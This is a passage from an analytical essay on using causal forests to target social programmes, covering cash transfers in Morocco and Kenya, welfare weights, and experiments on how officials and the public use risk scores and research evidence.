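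Rehill and Biddle tried the usual remedy of dropping variables of below-average importance and refitting the forest, but abandoned it because split counts are biased towards variables with many possible values. For future work, they suggest regressing the doubly robust scores on the competing explanations and interviewing families. The regression could separate family size from hunger only if enough small families were hungry and enough large ones were not.

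A second tree compares conditional transfers with the labelled transfer. Conditions lowered scores by 0.114 points (standard error 0.036) in families with a third school-aged child at home, but by only 0.005 points (standard error 0.036) in other families. Within the larger families, the loss was 0.168 points (standard error 0.059) if the first child listed in the survey, usually the eldest, was out of school, and 0.084 points (standard error 0.047) if that child was enrolled.

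Rehill and Biddle conclude from these results that disadvantaged children gained less from the payments and suffered more from the conditions. The evidence for the first claim is stronger. The gap by couscous spending is 0.168 points, with a standard error of about 0.06. The gap by enrolment is 0.084 points, with a standard error of about 0.075, and could easily be due to chance. The gap by family size is more reliable, but a large family is only a rough sign of poverty.

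A third tree, which compares the fingerprint group with the labelled transfer group, gives another reason for caution. It finds a statistically significant loss of 0.225 points in families with at least four school-aged children and a statistically significant gain of 0.283 points in families with only one. But the fingerprint readers hardly worked, so neither effect should exist unless the prospect of monitoring changed how families behaved. Patterns of this size can evidently come from chance or from other differences between the areas.

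None of the three trees splits on the child's sex, although the original evaluation found several differences by sex. As with Indigenous Australians in the schooling study, the absence of a split does not mean the effects were equal for girls and boys.

### Two policies from one finding

If the ministry accepts that poor children gain less and that conditions hurt them, it could drop the conditions. The poorest families may depend on their children's work and so be unable to meet an attendance rule, in which case they also lose the money. A labelled transfer would still reach them. Rehill and Biddle favour this reading and conclude that a labelled transfer, or possibly one with neither a label nor conditions, would help the poorest people in the sample most.

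The ministry could also drop the children who gain least. A payment to a family above the couscous threshold raises maths scores about 3.2 times as much as one to a family below it. If the ministry's only aim were to maximise the total gain in maths from a fixed number of payments, it should pay the families above the threshold. That would exclude about 80% of the children in the tree, including most of the poorest. The excluded children would lose a small but probably real gain, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.12 points.

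An official could use the same estimates to defend dropping the conditions or dropping the children from the programme. The two policies differ in whether they attribute the low effect to the programme or to the children. Most of the reasons Rehill and Biddle offer concern the programme and the test. Poor families may have missed payments because of the conditions, the payments were small by international standards, and the test may have been too hard to measure progress among the weakest pupils.

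The maths score also leaves out much of what the money was for. A family may have spent it on food or medicine, which the child's subtraction score would not show.

Rehill and Biddle cite a Kenyan trial in which conditions on cash transfers hurt the poorest families, and one in Burkina Faso in which conditions raised enrolment among girls and among children who had been out of school. An official in Burkina Faso would therefore have a reason to keep conditions for the kind of children that conditions seem to have harmed in Morocco.

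### Welfare weights

In the example of the two training plans, the welfare weight was a number that the official attached to a group. Economists often derive the weight from how well off a household is. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, describe a planner who chooses recipients to maximise

Σ W(Y_h(T_h))

where T_h is 1 if household h gets a grant and 0 if it doesn't, and Y_h is the household's consumption in each case. The function W rises with consumption, but less and less steeply, so an extra dollar counts for more in a poor household. If a grant raises consumption by a small amount Δ_h, it adds about

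W′(Y_h(0)) · Δ_h

to the total. The slope W′ is the household's welfare weight. It depends on what the household would have without the grant, and Δ_h is the treatment effect. Haushofer and colleagues mainly use the function

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α, which gives the weight W′(y) = e^(−αy)

When α is zero, every dollar counts the same. The larger α is, the more a poor household's gain counts.

In a hypothetical case, two one-person households, A and B, would consume $500 and $900 a year without a grant. A grant would raise A's consumption by $50 or B's by $80, and the planner can fund only one. The planner should choose A if A's weight is more than 80/50 = 1.6 times B's. The ratio of their weights is e^(400α), which is about 1.5 when α is 0.001 and 2.2 when α is 0.002. A planner with the lower α therefore helps B and one with the higher α helps A, although both read the same accurate estimates.

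The function is a simplification because it depends only on consumption. Haushofer and colleagues note that a planner could add further weights, for instance for groups with a history of disadvantage.

### One-off grants in western Kenya

The Kenyan trial tested grants from GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded and that gives cash to poor households. Each grant was worth $1,000, about three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year, and arrived in three instalments with no conditions. GiveDirectly offered a grant to every household with a thatched roof, 35–40% of households in this part of Siaya County. Researchers randomised 653 villages and surveyed households again 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start of payments.

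Haushofer and colleagues used data on 4,749 eligible households, including 16 characteristics from the first survey such as household size, livestock and the number of meals eaten the day before. These characteristics resemble the data in a proxy means test, the standard tool in poor countries for predicting who is poor from facts that are easy to check. They used a random forest to predict what each household would consume per person without a grant, and a causal forest to predict how much a grant would raise the household's total consumption. Each household's predictions came from models trained on other households.

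They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption (the most deprived) with the half predicted to gain most (the most affected). Only 26% of the most deprived half were also in the most affected half. If need and effect were unrelated, the figure would be about 50%. The overlap was also 26% for assets, and 45% for income.

The table's third column shows the half that a planner with α = 0.001 would choose using both predictions. The amounts are annual and in international dollars, which adjust for Kenya's lower prices. In these units the grant was worth $1,871.

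| | Most deprived half | Most affected half | Planner's choice with α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without a grant | $503 | $911 | about $550 |
| Gain in household consumption | $247 | $405 | $439 |
| People in the household | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Headed by a woman | 43% | 20% | 38% |
| Widowed respondent | 36% | 12% | 32% |

Sex and widowhood therefore matter a great deal to the choice of rule. If GiveDirectly switched from the most deprived half to the most affected half, the share of widows among recipients would fall from 36% to 12%, even though no rule mentions widows. A planner who uses both predictions keeps most of the widows, because some are very poor and also gain a lot. The group this planner selects is nearly as poor as the most deprived half and gains at least as much as the most affected half, so much of the apparent conflict between need and effect comes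 from considering only one at a time.

Household size was the most important predictor of both need and effect. Every household got the same sum, so larger households received less per person, but they gained more in total. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a household with several working adults can spare one for a risky but profitable venture. When each group's gain is divided by its average household size, the most deprived half gained more per person than the most affected half, about $83 compared with $67. An official who sees only the total gains or only the gains per person could draw the wrong conclusion about who benefits.

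The gap in total gains, $159 before rounding, is also uncertain. Haushofer and colleagues prefer an interval of −$31 to $268, from a bootstrap that resamples the data, but a second method gives $73 to $244. A separate test rejected the hypothesis that the grant raised consumption equally in every household, but gave no clear evidence that its effects on assets (p = 0.53) or income (p = 0.38) varied.

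A simpler method would have misled the planner more. An ordinary regression predicted a gain of $821 for the half of households it ranked as most affected, but those households gained only $351. The causal forest predicted a gain of $326 for a group that gained $405.

The choice of outcome matters too. The most deprived half gained slightly more than the most affected half on an index of food security, built from questions about skipped meals and hunger, but gained less in total food consumption ($73 against $131). Either difference could be due to chance, but a report that gave only one of them would suggest a different policy depending on which it gave.

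In Kenya, households with larger predicted gains in consumption also tended to have larger predicted gains in assets and income (correlations of 0.65 to 0.79). *Cash versus Kind* (2021), by contrast, used a causal forest to compare cash with a child nutrition programme in Rwanda and found that the advantage of cash on one outcome was a poor guide to its advantage on another. Choosing recipients by expected benefit looked promising there for an official with a single narrow goal, but it offered only modest gains in broader measures of welfare.

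### Which weights favour which rule

The next table shows how the planner's choice changes with α. The second column expresses α as an attitude to risk, by giving the guaranteed sum that a person would accept instead of a 50% chance of $100. The third gives the weight of a person who consumes $500 relative to one who consumes $900, as in the example of A and B. The last two columns show what share of each half the planner would include when choosing 50% of all households by their effect on welfare.

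| α | Sure sum | Relative weight at $500 | Share of the most deprived half chosen | Share of the most affected half chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | $49 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 20 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | $33 | 403 | 96% | 29% |

In the version published in the *American Economic Review*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that selecting recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. The preferences in the bottom row are extreme in this sense, since a dollar for the poorer person counts as much as $403 for the other. But the table includes no relative weights between 1.5 and 20, and many officials would probably choose one in that range.

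Officials who must choose between the most deprived half and the most affected half can make a rough calculation from the group averages. The most deprived half is the better choice if a dollar gained there counts, on average, for more than 405/247 = 1.64 times as much as a dollar gained in the most affected half. Allowing for the bootstrap interval, and holding the average of the two gains fixed, that threshold could be from 0.9 to 2.4. For an official who uses a weight of 3, which is not extreme, the most deprived half is therefore the better choice. Selecting people by both predicted deprivation and predicted effect would still be better than either rule, and this is the stronger argument against looking at deprivation alone.

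A planner can't determine the right α from the data. Haushofer and colleagues take 0.001 as a plausible value because a laboratory study in Nairobi found roughly that level of risk aversion. Linking risk to redistribution relies on the fairness argument that people who did not know whether they would be rich or poor might choose a policy much as they would choose a gamble. Someone who rejects that argument has no reason to derive welfare weights from people's aversion to risk.

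The welfare results also changed between versions of the study. In the 2022 working paper, a planner with α = 0.015 chose only 36% of the most deprived half, against 96% in the published article. The estimated gains for each half were the same in both versions. An official with strongly redistributive values who read the working paper would have received nearly the opposite advice, and checking the causal estimates would not have revealed the problem.

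### Inferring values from an allocation in Mexico

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, work in the opposite direction, starting from the actual allocation of PROGRESA, a Mexican cash transfer programme, and looking for the welfare weights that would make it the best choice. According to Haushofer and colleagues, the inferred preferences give weight to both deprivation and impact.

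The logic follows from the earlier formula. If a programme helps A and turns B away, and the choice was deliberate, then A's weight times A's gain must be at least as large as B's weight times B's gain. So

w_A / w_B ≥ Δ_B / Δ_A

If household A would gain $50 and household B would gain $80, choosing A implies that a dollar gained by A is given at least 1.6 times the weight of a dollar gained by B. Every comparison between a household in the programme and one outside it gives another bound, and thousands of these bounds together can narrow the range of possible weights.

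A government may put a group first because that group gains more from help, so a count of who receives help does not by itself show which group the government values more. In Flanders, migrants gained so much from short vocational training that an official could put them first with a relative weight as low as 0.36.

The inference depends on what the officials knew. Suppose they believed that A and B would each gain $65, gave A a relative weight of 1.2 and chose A. An analyst who uses the true gains would infer a weight of at least 1.6, mistaking part of the officials' error about the effects for a difference in values. Political pressure or convenience can also distort the inferred weight. GiveDirectly selected households with thatched roofs because roofs are easy to see, so its choice reveals little about how it values people with metal roofs.

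Inferred weights are still useful for holding a government to account. If a ministry claims to put the poorest first but its allocation implies the opposite, people can ask it why, and it then has to correct either the allocation or the claim.

### Narrower eligibility or universal provision

The Kenyan study is about which half of the households should get a grant. Rehill and Biddle, in their paper on fairness, fear that causal forests will encourage this kind of question. When a budget has to shrink, a ranking by effect shows exactly where to cut, even if everyone gains more than the programme costs. They therefore deny that such methods are ideologically neutral.

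The case for universal provision rests largely on considerations that treatment effects don't measure. People may support a programme more firmly if they are part of it, and a payment that everyone gets carries less stigma. Some people believe the state owes all its citizens certain kinds of help, whatever the effect. Universal payments also save the cost of deciding who qualifies.

That cost matters most for small payments. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) reports a median cost of $13 in international dollars to survey one household for a proxy means test. If four in ten households qualify, this comes to about $33 per recipient, which is less than 2% of a Kenyan grant but about two-thirds of a $50 payment. The paper also notes that registries often leave out many households, even in the poorest areas, and that a programme cannot assess households it has no data on. Money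 spent on finding these households is unavailable for larger transfers.

The usual reply is that budgets are limited. Suppose 38 of the 100 households in an average Kenyan village qualify, and each gets $1,000. Spreading the same money over the whole village would give each household $380, so the poorest would each lose $620. Rehill and Biddle accept that some goods are scarce, such as Covid-19 vaccines in the first months. But they answer that most programme budgets result from earlier political choices, and that a government can borrow or move money between departments. This is a fair point to make to a finance minister, but it is little help to an official who has to allocate a fixed sum next month.

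Some options fall between a universal payment and a fixed grant for a few. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) studies rules that can set a different amount for each household, with the amounts learned by minimising a measure of poverty. Such a rule could give a little to many people and more to the poorest, though many existing programmes pay only one or a few fixed amounts.

Restricting a programme can also affect people outside it. In the Kenyan trial, households that received nothing also spent more, and earlier work on the same trial estimated that each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by about $2.50. Haushofer and colleagues found no reliable pattern to which households gained most from their neighbours' grants. They could not properly test whether grants to some households benefited others more than grants to other households did, and ranking households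 by their own gain leaves out any such difference.

In 2023, Rehill and Biddle had no direct evidence on whether effect estimates push officials towards narrower programmes. Their own Moroccan study had the opposite result, since they looked for children who might benefit from conditions and ended up recommending fewer conditions. But they were already alert to the danger, and a treasury looking for savings might have interpreted the same trees differently.

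### Effect size and desert

A ranking by effect can also begin to look like a ranking of who deserves help, which Rehill and Biddle say confuses an empirical question with one about justice. They cite a study in Niger in which very poor people did better when they received a transfer by mobile phone instead of in cash. The study covered only areas with a mobile signal and supplied phones to households that had none. If the government extended the scheme to remote villages without a signal, people there would gain less. An official who excluded them for that reason would be denying help to poor people because they also lacked a signal.

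Effects still matter when deciding whom to help. Haushofer and colleagues observe that business training is wasted on people who cannot run a business, however poor they are. And if two households are equally poor but one would gain twice as much, that is a good reason to help it first. The effect is what one programme, in its present form, does for a person, so a low figure is a reason to consider another programme. Rehill and Biddle regard this as quite different from refusing help to save money.

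Haushofer and colleagues reach a similar view from the other side of the argument. They warn that choosing recipients by effect may deepen existing inequalities, because widows and households with few working-age adults gained less from the grants. Women and ethnic or religious minorities may face the same problem elsewhere if discrimination keeps them from using the money as profitably as others. Such groups might need larger sums, longer support or a different kind of help. The trial tested only a one-off grant, so it can't show whether a widow who gained little from $1,000 at once would have done better with a small pension.

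## Experiments on people who decide with algorithmic evidence

An estimate that widows gain less from a grant helps an official only if the official understands the figure, its uncertainty and what the trial did not test. Rehill and Biddle's definition of fairness depends on this understanding, and they suspect that models that are hard to understand can lead to worse decisions than traditional analysis. Researchers have tested parts of this argument in experiments with risk scores, advice about individuals and the results of programme evaluations.

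### Judging a risk score

Courts across the United States use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each read profiles of 25 real defendants and predicted the chance that each defendant, if released, would be arrested again or miss a court date. A random 304 of the participants also saw a risk score, calculated from age, type of offence, earlier arrests and convictions, and missed court dates. All the defendants had in fact been released, so Green and Chen could score each prediction as

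1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% for someone who then commits no violation scores 0.91. In the table, a false positive is a predicted risk of at least 50% for such a person.

| | Average accuracy score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the risk score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
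| The risk score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but most people who saw it would have done better to copy it. Only 24% of them beat it.

Participants' ratings of the score's accuracy and fairness also had no significant relation to how accurate and fair it was for the defendants they had seen. People who were more confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. Judging the score was hard in this experiment because everyone used the same tool, and its accuracy varied only with the 25 defendants each person happened to get. An official with a causal forest has a harder task, since nobody ever observes the true effects.

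To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared three figures for each defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here r is the risk score, and t and c are the average predictions of people who did and did not see it. If people predict 40% without the score and 52% with it, and the score is 60%, the influence is 0.6. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

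The score had about the same influence for black and white defendants when it was lower than participants' own predictions, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones (95% interval for the difference 0.02 to 0.25). Participants also predicted a risk above the score in 30% of predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. The resulting shift in predicted risk was small. Scores higher than participants' own predictions raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that is not quite significant (p = 0.076).

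Part of the pattern came from double counting. Participants tended to go above the score for people with many earlier convictions, although the score already included convictions, and black defendants had more of them on average. An official could make the same mistake with a causal forest by adjusting a migrant's estimate for poor Dutch when the estimate already reflects it.

Judges may behave differently from crowdworkers. Green and Chen report that after Kentucky required judges to consult a risk assessment in 2011, the share of defendants released immediately without bail money rose only slightly, to 35%, and then declined. The tool recommended such release for 90% of defendants.

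### Deference and stereotypes

Kentucky's judges may have shown algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Automation bias is the opposite error, in which people overlook a system's mistakes or follow its output despite contrary evidence. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. The paper also found that staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, so people with other information about a case can catch some errors.

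Rehill and Biddle describe the harm from inscrutable causal models as a kind of automation bias, and cite a 2023 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in the paper's three experiments, which they ran in the Netherlands. In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

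The second experiment, with 904 people, had the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. This tendency, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, did not differ significantly between algorithmic and human advice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Shortly before, a scandal over childcare benefits had exposed Dutch authorities' reliance on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences between civil servants and the public.

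These null results show that people don't defer to an algorithm more than to an expert, but not that they resist bad advice from either. Officials might therefore trust a misleading causal forest about as much as a misleading report from a consultant. That would weaken the argument that causal machine learning needs its own definition of fairness on the grounds that people defer to what they cannot understand.

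Professionals may also use advice mainly to confirm what they already believe. *‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers, who trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Adding explanations did not change their trust. Officers who keep their own judgement can correct a faulty system, but biased officers are unlikely to change their minds because of a fair system's recommendations. An accurate estimate that women gain as much from welding courses as men might likewise have little effect on an official who is already sure that women gain less.

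Advice can also change how people weigh their goals. A judge deciding on release must balance the risk of a new offence against the defendant's liberty, but a risk score estimates only the risk. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, argue that more accurate predictions may therefore fail to improve decisions. NeurIPS's *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of a talk on their joint experiments with pretrial release and lending, reports that participants who saw risk scores became more risk-averse. This complicates a definition that takes the decision-maker's values as given. For example, a report that measures months in work precisely but omits job security may lead an official to care less about security.

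### How officials value a programme's impact

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, came closer to policy evaluation. They studied 191 officials from 22 US federal agencies whose work involves evidence about programmes. Each official read descriptions of six hypothetical programmes and stated the most their department should pay for each. Toma and Bell randomly varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed a final outcome, such as health, or only an intermediate one, such as clicks on an advertisement. A programme's impact in person-years is the number of people it reached multiplied by how long its effects lasted, after converting intermediate outcomes into final ones.

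They then estimated the elasticity of officials' valuations with respect to impact. At an elasticity of 1, a programme with ten times the impact is worth ten times as much to the official. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued such a programme only about twice as highly.

Part of this may reflect what officials want, since an official may value launching a programme almost regardless of how many people it reaches. To find out whether difficulty also played a part, Toma and Bell tested two aids that added no new facts. One showed a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side. The other, an impact calculator, converted each total cost into an annual cost per person helped. They repeated the experiment with 500 members of the public, who also tried both aids together.

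| Presentation | Officials: elasticity | Officials: value of ten times the impact | Public: elasticity | Public: value of ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.33 | 2.1 times | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times | 0.46 | 2.9 times |
| Impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times | 0.38 | 2.4 times |
| Both | not tested | not tested | 0.60 | 4.0 times |

The aids worked mostly by lowering the value people put on weak programmes. Using the aids did not make people more sensitive to impact when they later decided without them. Officials were more sensitive to impact when the programmes came from their own policy area.

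Only 13% of the invited officials completed the survey, and their choices were hypothetical. Real funding decisions often take months and involve colleagues. Even so, these officials work with evidence, and the descriptions listed the three relevant facts in separate bullet points, which probably made the task easier than it would be with a 40-page evaluation.

Officials' muted sensitivity to impact could distort decisions about who gets help. In Flanders, migrants gained 2.8 times as much from short vocational training as people born in Belgium. If officials responded to that gap with an elasticity of 0.33, they would act as if the ratio were 1.4 and give migrants priority only at a welfare weight above 0.71, although the estimates justify priority at any weight above 0.36. In Kenya, the error would favour the poor. The most affected half of households gained 1.64 times as much as the most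 deprived half, but officials would treat the ratio as 1.18 and choose the most deprived half at a lower weight than the estimates support. Toma and Bell measured reactions to the total impact of programmes, so it is a guess that officials respond to differences between groups in the same way.

The calculator also contains a value judgement, because it counts a year of benefit equally whoever receives it. For the two training plans, it would show that plan 1 costs less per month of work gained. An official who gives group B a weight of 2 would then be even more likely to choose the wrong plan. A calculator suited to Rehill and Biddle's definition would show the gain for each group and the weight at which the better plan changes. The side-by-side display is easier to adapt, because one table can show both plans' effects on each group.

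### Good news and wide intervals

*How Research Affects Policy* found that political leaders of Brazilian municipalities sought out research findings and changed their beliefs after reading them. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) examined whether policymakers change their beliefs by the right amount. It surveyed 400 people through workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

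Participants first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a cash transfer or school meals programme on enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical study results and gave their probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville calculated how far each person moved towards the new evidence:

new belief = old belief + k · (study result − old belief)

For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the study result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If the two variances are equal, k is 0.5 and the new belief is 4. If the study's variance is four times that of the official's belief, k is 0.2 and the new belief is 3.4.

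Participants changed their beliefs more when the results were better than expected. In the broader of two samples, this raised k by 0.17 (standard error 0.06). In the narrower sample, limited to people whose new belief lay between their old one and the study result, the difference was 0.08 and not significant. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, but this was significant in only one of three analyses. The data are noisy, since about 45% of the values of k imply that people moved away from the evidence or overshot it.

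Vivalt and Coville simulated the effect of both biases over six studies, starting from the participants' actual beliefs. A typical participant would end up expecting a gain of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but began with higher and more confident expectations. The two groups' biases did not differ significantly.

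People did respond to uncertainty when they were dividing real money. In another part of the survey, 308 participants split a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would be carried out. When the results for cash transfers had wider intervals, participants gave 8.4 percentage points less of the sum to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. It is therefore worth including intervals in a report, even if readers give them too little weight.

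Presentation also mattered in a follow-up on Mechanical Turk, where people bid up to 100 tokens for study results of varying precision. The table shows average bids, and each row describes the same levels of precision.

| | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Bids that follow Bayes' rule | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Bids when shown sample sizes | 25.9 | 14.6 |
| Bids when shown 95% intervals | 22.4 | 17.4 |

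Seeing sample sizes brought people closer to the ideal, though still far from it. They also bid more for the same result when it came with a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, so many evidently misunderstood confidence intervals. In a separate exercise on predicting temperatures, workshop participants moved further towards the evidence when they saw the range of the middle half of the values as well as a confidence interval. This larger shift helps when readers ignore evidence, but could do harm when the evidence is weak.

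The bidding results are another reason to show each group's size beside its interval. Some estimates for small groups will be very high by chance, and a reader who welcomes good news and overlooks wide intervals will take them too seriously.

Sample sizes can mislead as well, because a large study may still be badly confounded. *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) reports that education officials preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own. Toma and Bell read this and related work as evidence that policymakers give less weight to whether a study's design supports its causal claim. An official with these preferences might trust a causal forest trained on a million administrative records more than a small trial that avoids confounding.

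### An experiment that would test the definition

None of these experiments compares decisions made from a causal forest with decisions made from a conventional evaluation, or checks whether people's choices match their own values. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias and algorithm aversion at the US Military Academy and in the general public, which also differs from policy evaluation. So there is still little direct evidence for Rehill and Biddle's reasonable suspicion that complex models lead to worse decisions.

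Researchers could test this directly by setting the true effects themselves, as the organisers of the mindset challenge did, and generating data from them. One analyst would fit a causal forest to the data, and another would run a regression comparing groups chosen in advance. Each official would then read one of five reports and choose between pairs of programmes like the two training plans.

| Report | What the choices would measure |
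|---|---|
| True effects for each group | How consistently officials follow their own values when nothing is uncertain |
| Estimated averages only | The cost of leaving out the groups |
| Conventional evaluation with group effects | The standard that the forest has to match |
| Causal forest with the usual graphs and importance scores | Whether the forest, as researchers now present it, helps or harms |
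| Causal forest with group sizes, effects and intervals | Whether better presentation solves the problem |

Before reading anything, each official would choose between pairs of guaranteed outcomes, such as one month of work for a member of group B or x months for a member of group A. If the official is indifferent when x is 2, group B's welfare weight is 2. An official who refuses such trade-offs could state a rule instead. The researchers should repeat these questions afterwards, because the experiments with risk scores suggest that a report can change what its readers care about.

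Let V(d) be the true value of plan d at the official's own weight. The best plan is d*, the plan that the report's estimates favour at that weight is d_r, and the plan the official chooses is d. The loss is

V(d*) − V(d) = [V(d*) − V(d_r)] + [V(d_r) − V(d)]

The first bracket is the loss from errors in the report, and the second is the loss from how the official used it. Suppose an official with a weight of 2 is choosing between the two training plans, worth 3.4 and 3.55. If a forest understates plan 2's advantage for group B so much that plan 1 looks better, an official who trusts it loses 0.15, all because of errors in the report. If the report is accurate but the official looks only at the averages, the loss is also 0.15, and better modelling would not prevent it. The second bracket is negative when an official rightly distrusts a bad report.

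If officials lose more with the forest than with the conventional evaluation, the forest is less fair by Rehill and Biddle's definition. The researchers should compare losses separately for officials with low and high weights, because a report can help some officials and mislead others. They could also include programmes that benefit everyone by more than they cost, and let officials offer them to everyone. That would test whether a ranking by effect leads officials to restrict a programme needlessly.

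Recruiting enough officials is a practical problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 60% to 70%, the experiment would need about 350 choices for each report if every choice came from a different person. Toma and Bell recruited only 191 officials in total. If each official made six choices, and those choices had a correlation of 0.1, about 90 officials per report would be enough, so 191 officials could compare two reports but not five.

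Even a well-run test would leave out much of real policymaking. Ministries discuss evidence in groups and can ask the analyst questions. The weights people state in a survey also may not be the ones they act on. Letting small teams question the analyst would make the test slower and more expensive, but governments would learn more from it.

### Responsibility gaps and convenient opacity

The test assumes that officials want to read the evidence accurately. Some may prefer not to understand it, because people usually blame someone for a bad decision only if that person could have known better and acted differently. If nobody could, there is a responsibility gap. Suppose a forest understates what migrants gain from a course and leads a ministry to close the course to them. The migrants lose out, and everyone involved has a plausible excuse: the analyst followed standard practice, the official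 had no way to spot the error, and the software's developers never saw the data.

People who believe that the system is in charge may also feel less responsible for what it does. Green and Chen cite research on the "moral buffer" that automation can create between people and the results of their decisions.

A minister who wants to cut support for migrants could exploit this by commissioning a model that nobody can follow, quoting its low estimates and presenting the cut as a technical finding. Rehill and Biddle's definition works badly in this case, because the minister has already made the value judgement and is using the model to hide it.

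However, the excuse fails if the minister chose an unreadable analysis when a readable one was available, because the minister could have known better and remains responsible for what follows. Outsiders can make that argument only if they know what the ministry asked for, so publishing the ministry's request along with the results would help. A rule that any decision based on a causal forest must also cite a plain table of group effects would help too.

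Researchers could look for this behaviour by letting officials choose between the forest's graphs and the plain table before an unpopular decision. Some officials would know that they must defend the decision in public, while the others would stay anonymous. If those who expect blame choose the graphs more often, they are probably using opacity as protection. But having to answer to others reduces automation bias, so the same pressure might instead make officials read more carefully.
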